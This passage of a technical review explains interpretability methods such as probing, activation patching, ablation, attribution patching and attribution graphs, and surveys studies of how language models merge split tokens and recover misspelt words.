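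A control for a probe has to test the specific alternative explanation for the probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation saved from a model's written reasoning would help when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

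A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be relying only on their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words alone, without model activations, and compared them with probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. After training on sentences that compare the sizes of numbers, the word classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing. The published probes scored 0.97, so they were picking up something beyond wording. A harder test was to train on sentences that say one number is larger than another and test on sentences that say it is smaller. The word classifier scored 0.00. The probes scored 0.07 on a 13-billion-parameter model, which means they were wrong almost every time, and 0.55 on one with 70 billion.

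### Information that is present but unused

A good probe score shows that the information is recoverable from the activations, but later layers may never use it. For example, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models (models before any training to act as assistants) on statements that a city is not in a given country. In all six, a linear probe on the last token perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones, but the models' own answers were often much worse. Laubrock measured those answers with $d'$, the distance between a model's responses to true and false statements relative to their spread. A score of 0 means that the responses don't distinguish true statements from false ones, a negative score means that they tend to be backwards, and the maximum in this test was 4.54. The OLMo 2 base model scored 0.80 and the Apertus base model scored −0.88.

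After fine-tuning on example dialogues, OLMo 2 scored 3.36 and Apertus reached the maximum. The probes had already been perfect before fine-tuning, so the training had changed how the models turned the information into an answer. Laubrock also trained a probe on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. It got them backwards in both base models because it had learned to detect whether the city and country belonged together, and it ignored the negation. The base models may have answered on the same basis, but Laubrock did not test this statement by statement.

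Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information by erasing it. If a probe for a yes-or-no property reads the direction $w$, the researcher removes the part of each activation that lies along $w$ and lets the model continue:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If a model does worse on a task after researchers erase some information from its activations, that information probably contributed to its performance. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold another copy of the information elsewhere. Erasure can also miss some of the information or damage something else encoded along the same direction in the activations.

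### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

If decodable information were a good guide to behaviour, models with better probe scores should perform better. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to recover each sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet open the desk", for example, the tree links "keys" to "open". Two of the probes learned to match distances between words in the tree, and a third predicted which word each word depends on. Each probe's score was the share of links it recovered.

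Researchers measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one that is ungrammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet opens the desk." A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

Differences in probe scores explained at most about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy across the 32 models, and the relationship was not statistically significant for any of the three probes. When Agarwal and colleagues looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found significant correlations only for agreement between a word such as "herself" and the noun it refers to, and only with two of the three probes. Even these correlations may be due to chance, because a control probe trained on similarity in word meaning, which should have no bearing on grammar, significantly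 predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

The researchers then examined individual sentences from four difficult test sets in which one link, such as the one between subject and verb, should matter most. In three of the sets, for most models, whether the model found that link matched whether it passed the test in only 40% to 60% of cases.

Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to grammatical performance in these models. The models may still have used syntax, because the probes tested only for parse trees in a particular mathematical form, and a model could use syntactic information in another. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any activations, so they could not test what the models used. So finding an intact parse tree after someone has rearranged a sentence does not establish that the model will answer correctly, or that the tree is the reason if it does.

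### Whether truth probes survive rewording

A probe trained on one wording can fail on another because the information now lies along a different direction. If a new probe trained on the reworded text also fails, the information itself has become harder to recover.

Existing probes vary in how well they withstand rewording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) identified an honesty direction in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction's AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, even those that only replaced words. A probe for correct answers in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) kept an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions in Qwen2-7B, but this test was easier because the rewording only added openings such as "Simply put" to the answers.

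A probe's results also depend on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. From layer 4 the probes were nearly perfect on the original kind of statement, but in layers 4 to 10 they labeled nearly all the negated ones backwards, true as false and false as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A researcher who had checked only early layers would have concluded that the model had no general representation of truth.

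Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on each altered version of the text. They tested ten open models from four families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on statements and question–answer pairs from four datasets. The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, translation into French and Spanish, and "Yoda speak", which reorders a sentence as in "Much to learn, you still have." To measure how unusual each version was for a model, they used perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the tokens less predictable:

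$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigned to token $u_i$ given the tokens before it. On the simplest dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96 with the original text. AUCs fell as perplexity rose, across all datasets and types of probe. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and slight in Gemma-3 4B. Translation, however, lowered AUCs without raising perplexity. Negation did not lower AUCs with a nonlinear probe, so the failures of older probes on negated text probably came from the probes themselves.

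Haller and colleagues also looked separately at exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly on the benchmark. The probe scores for these started higher but declined about as fast, so the representation of truth was no more stable when the model had answered the clean question correctly.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle, and their newly trained probes support this much more strongly than earlier evidence did. But the probes read only the last token of each statement, and Yoda speak changes which word comes last, so some of the decline could reflect information that had moved to another token. Even without probes, when the researchers asked the model directly whether statements were true, the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" separated true statements from false ones less well as the text became more unusual.

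### Measuring how far a representation has moved

A simpler approach is to measure how much the manipulation changed the activations. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the clean and manipulated activations at one position:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert h' \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine distance is one minus this value. Restoration would appear as a rise in cosine distance in early layers followed by a fall in later ones.

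The size of a change in an activation does not determine its effect on the answer. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, and the decision margin equals the first. The clean activation is (1, 10). A manipulation that changes it to (1, −10) nearly reverses its direction, with a cosine of −0.98, but the margin is still 1. Another manipulation changes it to (−1, 10). The cosine is 0.98, so the direction is almost unchanged, but the margin falls to −1 and the answer is wrong. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a large change can lie mostly in directions that later layers do not use for the question.

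Cosine similarity can still be informative. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences, then measured the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted activations at the last token. Among inputs with the same amount of corruption, it predicted which ones the model would still get right, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. In five pretrained language models, a linear probe on the whole activation detected information about success that the cosine did not capture.

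Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares representations across a whole set of texts. It measures whether texts that are similar to each other in one representation are also similar in the other. Let each row of $X$ be the activation for one clean text, and let the same row of $Y$ be the activation for its manipulated twin, after subtracting the average from every column. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

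where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It does not change if someone rotates all the activations in one set together, so researchers can use it to compare layers or different models, where the individual numbers don't correspond.

Laubrock used CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of activations are, to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions on the same texts. In the Gemma 3 models, CKA fell as low as 0.42 at the tokens of the text. Yet probes trained on one version worked almost as well on the other, so the information they used was in much the same place even though the activations had changed substantially. CKA is also biased upwards when there are far fewer samples than dimensions. Laubrock had 238 texts and about 4,000 numbers per activation, so a score near 1 is weak evidence that two representations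 are the same.

### Activation patching

He and colleagues' swaps of attention-head outputs are an example of activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that works as follows for a question with typos:

1. Run the model on the clean question and save its activations.
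2. Run it on the manipulated question and record the decision margin.
3. Run it on the manipulated question again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head at one token, with its value from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new margin.
5. Repeat for other heads, layers and tokens.

Recovery is the share of the damage that the patch undoes:

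$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{manipulated}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{manipulated}}}$$

Suppose that Jupiter's margin over its nearest rival, $M$, falls from 4.0 on the clean question to −1.0 after the typos. If patching one head raises $M$ to 2.5, recovery is $(2.5 + 1.0)/(4.0 + 1.0) = 3.5/5.0$, or 70%, and the model chooses Jupiter again. A patch with no effect gives 0%, and one that lowers $M$ further gives a negative figure. Some patches raise $M$ above its clean value, which gives a figure above 100%.

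The formula is unreliable when the manipulation did little damage. If the typos had lowered the margin only from 4.0 to 3.8, a chance increase of 0.1 would count as 50% recovery. Researchers therefore often leave out such cases. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which replaced drug names with invented ones, kept only questions where the replacement lowered the probability of the answer by more than 10 percentage points. Patching is thus better suited to explaining failures than robustness, because manipulation does little damage to a robust model.

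Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure effects with logit differences, because the contributions of different components to a logit difference roughly add up. Effects on probability don't add up this way, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of metric can also change which tokens appear important. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out much more when they measured probability instead of logit difference.

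Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Pairing the clean question with the misspelt one helps researchers find where the typos disrupt the model's processing. Pairing the clean question with "Which planet has the smallest mass?" helps them find where the model represents whether the question asks for the largest or smallest mass. Neither pair would reveal a component that detects that the question is about planets, because both questions in each pair are about planets.

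### Sufficient to restore, necessary to maintain

Researchers can patch in either direction. Copying a clean activation into the manipulated run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying a manipulated activation into the clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary to maintain it. The share of the damage that this second patch causes is

$$\text{damage} = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{manipulated}}}$$

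The head that gave 70% recovery might cause little damage. If putting its manipulated output into the clean run lowers the margin only from 4.0 to 3.5, the damage is 10%. In that case, the head's clean output can largely restore the answer, but the model can still answer correctly without it.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain such differences with two simple circuits. In the first, a later component needs the outputs of both head A and head B, while in the second, either output is enough. In each case, the manipulation has corrupted both outputs.

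| How the circuit works | Copy A's clean output into the manipulated run | Copy A's manipulated output into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |
| Either A or B is enough | Answer becomes right | Answer stays right |

Redundant heads, one possible reason for robustness, show the pattern in the bottom row. A researcher who patched one head at a time, and only from the manipulated run into the clean one, would conclude that neither of two redundant heads mattered. Disabling both together would show that the model needs at least one of them.

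Ablation also tests whether a component is necessary, but it doesn't require a manipulated version of the question. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better, since zero has no special meaning inside a model, but in most cases they recommend patching instead of either. Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, including information that both versions of the question share, and may put the model in a state that no real input would produce.

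### Where a patch works at different depths

Repeating a patch at many layers can show how information moves. Laubrock did this with the negated statements, copying activations from the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 into the base version. The table shows how much of the improvement in $d'$ each patch carried over.

| Layer | Tokens of the statement | Tokens after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
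| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, the activations at the statement itself carried most of the improvement. By layer 16, the tokens after the statement carried nearly all of it. The percentages in a row don't have to add up to 100%, because both patches can carry the same information. In Apertus, by contrast, the statement tokens never carried more than 23%, and the tokens after the statement already carried 96% by layer 10.

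As Laubrock notes, a patch shows where a difference is at a given layer, but not which computation produced it. By layer 16, the later tokens already contained any information that lower layers had moved to them from the statement. For the same reason, if patching a misspelt word stops having an effect in later layers, the model may have corrected the word, or the relevant information may already have moved to other tokens.

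### Ceilings and floors

A recovery figure is hard to judge without knowing the highest and lowest values a researcher could expect. To find the highest, a researcher can copy the clean run's residual stream at every position of one layer into the manipulated run. If the clean and manipulated questions have the same number of tokens, all later computation is then identical to the clean run, so recovery is 100% whatever the mechanism is. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls this kind of patch uninformative for that reason, and patches only the last token before the model's choice. Patching every position is still a useful check on the code, because anything other than 100% means there is a mistake.

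The ceiling on recovery can be lower if part of the manipulation remains in place. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) added learned vectors before logic questions to change models' answers, then copied clean activations to the prompt's original tokens but not to the added vectors. In 24 cases with a Gemma model, copying the activations for all the original tokens at one layer gave 79% recovery. Copying them for only the answer token gave 1%, and copying them for the tokens of the logical argument gave about zero. Restoring the prompt at that layer can therefore largely undo the change, but neither of these two parts was enough, so the exact location remains unknown.

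For the lowest value, a researcher can copy activations from an unrelated question or patch randomly chosen heads, because a patch can appear to help simply by disrupting the model. In the Jupiter example, suppose a random patch destroys all information about the answer, so the four options get equal logits. The margin rises from −1.0 to 0, which the formula counts as 20% recovery. A head that recovers 25% is then barely better than random disruption. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of individual answers as well as the difference between them. Barez and colleagues report that many interpretability papers lack simple baselines such as random activations.

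### When a typo changes the number of tokens

Patching assumes that each position in one run corresponds to a position in the other. A typo can break this correspondence. "Largest" may be one token, while "largset" becomes "larg" and "set". The sixth token is then "mass" in the clean question and "set" in the manipulated one, and the rest of the manipulated question is shifted by one position.

The simplest solution is to discard pairs of different lengths. *What's in a Name?* kept only sets of prompts in which both the drug names and the full prompts had the same number of tokens, which left 168 sets. Garg and Beck patched their pretrained models only on inputs with replaced or misspelt words, and left out those with deleted words or added sentences. Discarding pairs can bias the results. Typos that split a word into more tokens may also be the most damaging, so a study that leaves them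 out could overstate how well the model handles typos.

Other researchers match tokens by their role in the text. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* added vectors that shifted the whole prompt by $m$ positions, so it matched token $i$ in one run to token $i + m$ in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* used fixed headings in its prompts as anchors and matched the tokens between them in proportion to their distance from each anchor. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) labels stretches of text that have the same role in different examples, so that it can analyse examples of different lengths together. When a single word is misspelt, a researcher can patch only its last token, where the model has read the whole word. All these methods require a judgement about which tokens correspond, and a wrong match can look like a failure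 to recover.

### From single components to circuits

Patching individual components doesn't show how they work together. Path patching changes what one component receives from another while leaving the rest of the model alone. For the connection $e_{ij}$ from component $i$ to component $j$, the effect is

$$s_{ij} = M(x) - M\big(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}\big)$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the value that the connection carried in the other run. Suppose that an early head picks up "largest" and patching it changes the answer. It might affect the answer directly, or a later head might use its output to find Jupiter. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching can tell them apart.

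Testing everything this way is slow. Patching each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160m at each of 20 tokens would take 2,880 runs for a single question, and there are far more connections than heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once using the gradient, which gives the change in the margin for a tiny change in each activation:

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot \big(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{manipulated}}\big)$$

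This takes one run on each version of the question and one backward pass to compute the gradients. In the Jupiter example, if the formula predicts an increase of 1.5 for a head, that head's estimated recovery is 30%.

The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Garg and Beck tested a similar assumption. They moved activations in steps from their clean to their corrupted values and compared the resulting change in the answer's logit with the change predicted from the gradient. The prediction was close for the first quarter of the distance, but over the full distance the errors were roughly eight times as large for inputs the model got wrong as for those it got right. Attribution patching is therefore likely to be least accurate on inputs where a manipulation succeeded, so researchers should confirm its most important results with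 ordinary patching.

Circuit discovery uses these measurements to look for a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. ACDC, an automated method, starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each connection in turn, discards those whose effect is below a chosen threshold, and continues from the ones that remain. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to score all the connections. A researcher can then keep the highest-scoring ones. Other methods learn which connections the model can lose without changing its behaviour.

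Researchers test whether the resulting circuit is sufficient by keeping it intact on the clean question and giving every other connection its value from the manipulated run. If the model still answers correctly, the circuit is enough for that question. They test whether the circuit is necessary by disrupting it and leaving the rest of the model alone. Barez and colleagues note that strict sufficiency and strict necessity are hard to achieve, because models often have several pathways to the same answer. A circuit can also depend on which examples the researcher used. One found on correctly spelt questions may leave out components that help the model with misspelt ones.

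### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of attention heads and MLPs can be hard to interpret, because the same component often does several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic addressed this by training a replacement for the MLPs in an 18-layer language model. The replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the MLPs' outputs using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might respond to superlatives and another to planets.

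An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced one another and the answer on a single prompt. The strength of the connection from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} z_s \; v_{\text{in},t}^{\top}\; J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ describes how a change at the source's position reaches the target's position through the residual stream and the attention heads. The sum covers every layer where the source writes before the target reads.

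A researcher studying typos could draw one graph for "largest" and another for "largset". If the model restores the word, the pieces "larg" and "set" should activate some of the same features as "largest", and those features should lead to Jupiter in both graphs. The researcher would then switch these features off in the original model and see whether it still answers correctly. Without that test, the graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes a replacement model. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) made such tests easier by introducing a free library for drawing these graphs and intervening on features, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

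The replacement imitates the MLPs imperfectly, and the graph includes the missing part as "error nodes", which affect the answer but have no interpretation. These errors could be larger for misspelt text if the transcoder was trained on little of it. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given. A graph can therefore include information that a head moved from "largset" to "mass", but it can't explain why the head attended to "largset", which may be the main thing to explain for a misspelt question. Researchers also have to remove or group many of the nodes before they can make sense of a graph.

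Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. Some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. Understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words, so comparing hundreds of pairs of clean and manipulated prompts is difficult.

### Which claims each method supports

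The claims below assume that the researcher has used suitable controls. They apply to the model and the kinds of input tested.

| Method | Question it answers | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Can a simple classifier recover the information? | The information is present at this layer and token |
| Cosine similarity and CKA | How much did the manipulation change the representation? | The representations are similar or different, whether or not the difference matters |
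| Amnesic probing | Does erasing the information change the behaviour? | If performance falls, the erased direction contributed to the behaviour |
| Patching from clean to manipulated | Does the clean activation restore the answer? | The activation is sufficient to undo a given share of the damage |
| Patching from manipulated to clean | Does the manipulated activation break the answer? | The clean activation is necessary to maintain the answer |
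| Ablation | Does the model need this component? | If performance falls, the behaviour depends on the component |
| Attribution patching | Which components are worth testing? | These components probably matter, pending a direct test |
| Path patching | Does one component act directly on another? | This connection carries part of the effect |
| Circuit discovery with tests of the whole circuit | Which components and connections produce the behaviour together? | The circuit is sufficient, necessary or both on the tested inputs |
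| Attribution graph | Which features led to this answer? | A hypothesis about one prompt, which interventions on the original model can test |

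## How does a model read through misspelt and corrupted words?

A single wrong letter can change every token in a word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which the tokenizer keeps whole, and "youneg", which it splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which suggests youth. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that token vectors don't fully encode a token's letters, so the model can't simply compare the spellings either. When a model spells out a token, much of the reconstruction of its letters happens in later layers. Even so, models often answer a misspelt question as if they had read the intended word.

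A typo puts wrong letters in a word and also breaks up its token. Researchers can study the effect of the broken token separately by spelling the word correctly but splitting it in unusual places.

### Correctly spelt words in unusual pieces

A tokenizer normally splits a given word the same way every time. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead split the text of 20 benchmarks either at random or into single characters. The three models they tested had never seen such token sequences in training but kept most of their normal performance.

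| Model | Kept with random pieces | Kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73% | 62% |

Performance generally fell as the pieces got smaller, but on a few tasks the unusual pieces helped. Llama's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when each character was its own piece. Its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

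### How a model merges the pieces

The usual explanation is detokenisation, in which the early layers merge the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022 research on a model with neurons that responded to "Libertarian", even though the tokeniser had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can recover words that are normally a single token after they are split, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They looked for the vocabulary token whose input vector was most similar to the residual stream at the last piece, and counted the word as recovered if that token was the original word. In Llama 2 7B, over 80% of words were recovered at the best layer, about halfway through the model, and 93% were recovered in at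 least one layer.

Many words have no token of their own, so there is no vector to compare them with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the activation of each word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model reproduced 64% of the words from the best layers, but it could not reproduce 23% from any layer.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find which components of Llama 2 7B merge the pieces of a split word. They measured success by the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the representations of the last piece and of the same word as a single token. By this measure, the model merged "po" and "or" into "poor" well, but failed to merge "err" and "or" into "error". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first piece.

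They then copied the attention output at the last piece from successful runs into failed ones. In the model's second layer, this closed 53% of the gap, moving the run with "error" about halfway towards representing "poor". No other single component had a larger effect. But for pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

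Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. Words split into more pieces took more layers to merge. In Llama 2 7B, most of the merging was complete by the third layer for words in two pieces and by the seventh for words in six.

Where a word is split can determine whether the merging works. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted almost the same next words as after "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. A linear probe on the third layer predicted whether the merging would succeed, with an AUC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. But the test included only the most and least successful fifths of splits, and those in between would be harder to predict.

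These experiments needed the intact word as a reference, so they covered only single-token words. They left out many rare words, technical terms and names that a tokenizer always splits.

### Whether the answer depends on the merged word

A word that can be read from the activations could be a by-product that later layers don't use. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested this with questions cut into single characters. At every layer, they measured the share of the question's normal tokens that they could read from the activations. A token counted if it was among the five best matches at any character. The table shows the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

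| Model | Tokens readable at the best layer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | −35.8 |

The number of words a model eventually recovers is therefore a poor guide to its robustness, and how early it recovers them seems to matter more. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama recovered only about a quarter early and most of the rest much later. Within a model family, larger models recovered more words early and lost less accuracy. Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion.

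Yang and colleagues then removed the recovered words by subtracting the direction that represents each whole word from the residual stream at that word's characters, starting at a chosen layer and continuing to the last. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, removing the small share of words recovered early caused most of the drop in accuracy. Blocking attention between the characters of the same word followed a similar pattern, and blocking it in the first five layers also made fewer words readable.

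This is the best evidence that models use the merged words. A control would make it stronger, because an intervention that starts in an early layer also alters every later layer and so disrupts more of the computation. Removing an unrelated word's direction from the same layers would show how much of the loss comes from disruption alone. The attention-blocking intervention has a similar weakness, since as defined it also stops each character from attending to itself.

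### Wrong letters add to the damage

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their test with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or inserting one. At the best layer, Llama 2 7B recovered about 40% of the misspelt words, half the rate for correctly spelt words that had been split into pieces. It recovered 66% of the misspelt words in at least one layer, compared with 93% of the correctly spelt ones. The model can therefore still merge the pieces of many misspelt words, but it fails much more often than with correct spelling.

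Restoration also works less well the more letters are wrong. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, they compared the last piece of the scrambled word with the intact word at each layer. The two were unrelated at the start and became more similar in later layers, as the restoration explanation predicts. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the similarity was almost complete by the last layer. With all of them scrambled, it reached only about 0.5, and in the largest model it peaked and then declined.

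Human readers use context to work out a badly scrambled word, but these models barely did. When Wei and colleagues replaced all the surrounding words with underscores, the scrambled word's similarity to the intact word hardly changed, even for the most scrambled words. This may not hold for short words. Every word in the experiment had at least ten letters, so its pieces contained many more clues than "teh" does. Even when similarity is low, a model can sometimes work out the correct answer from the rest of the question.

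### The search for typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues looked for individual neurons and attention heads that correct typos. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only definitions that a model answered correctly without typos. They then used gradients to find the words that mattered most to the answer, and inserted a random letter or digit into one or more of them.

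To separate the effect of the wrong letter from the effect of the broken token, they also made a split version of each definition. If the typo turned "young" into "you" and "neg", the split version might have "y" and "oung", which is the same number of pieces with the correct spelling. They scored each MLP neuron $n$ by how much more active it was on the typos than on either of the other versions:

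$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\big)$$

Here $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation at the altered words and at the positions where the model produces the answer. For example, a neuron that averages 2.0 on typos, 0.5 on clean text and 1.8 on split words scores only 0.2, because it responds mainly to word splitting. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons".

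When each definition contained one typo, the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many typo neurons in the middle layers and the last fifth. The Gemma 2 models had many in the first fifth and the middle, but few in the last fifth. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that early and late neurons correct typos using nearby tokens, while those in the middle use the wider context. They base these roles on an earlier theory of what each stage of a transformer does, but a neuron's location does not show its function. The scrambled words also give some reason to doubt that context plays a large part.

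### What happens without the typo neurons

When Tsuji and colleagues set these neurons' outputs to zero in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.73 on misspelt definitions and fell further, from 1.00 to 0.84, on clean ones. If the neurons specialised in correcting typos, accuracy on clean definitions should have barely changed.

To see how much of the loss was specific to typos, we can compare it with the loss expected if removing the neurons harmed reading in general. In that case, the model would lose the same proportion of its correct answers on clean and misspelt text. Gemma 2 2B kept 84% of its correct answers on clean text, so its accuracy with typos should fall from 0.86 to 0.86 × 0.84 = 0.72. It actually fell to 0.73. The last column of the table gives the predicted accuracy for all ten models.

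| Model | Typos, before removal | Clean, after removal | Typos, after removal | Typos, predicted from general harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
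| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In six models, the general harm from removing typo neurons accounts for the whole loss of accuracy on text with typos. In Llama 3.2 1B and three of the Qwen models, accuracy with typos was 4 to 6 points lower than this harm would predict, so some of their typo neurons may have a more specific role. The typo neurons are important, because removing the same number of random neurons had little effect on accuracy without typos in all models except Llama 3.2 1B. But they seem mostly to help the model handle ordinary text, and Tsuji and colleagues also suggest that they help to process grammar and word structure in general.

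As Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge, the score also doesn't show whether a neuron is more active on misspelt text because it corrects the typo or because the typo has disrupted it. In Gemma 2 9B and 27B, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the model got the answer wrong than when it got it right, which suggests that some of them respond to disruption.

The choice of definitions also complicates the results, because Tsuji and colleagues kept those for which the model gave the correct word the highest probability. These answers probably had large decision margins, so many could have stayed correct even if the model didn't correct the typo.

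The evidence for "typo heads" is weaker. Tsuji and colleagues looked for heads whose attention became more focused or more spread out on misspelt text, and the most distinctive ones spread their attention more widely. Switching off the top 1.5% of heads gave inconsistent results. It lowered clean accuracy less than switching off the same number of random heads in Gemma 2 27B (to 0.69, against 0.35), but more in Qwen 2.5 3B (to 0.46, against 0.97). Accuracy with typos fell roughly in step with clean accuracy in both models, so the heads do not appear to specialise in typos.

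### Six kinds of corruption compared

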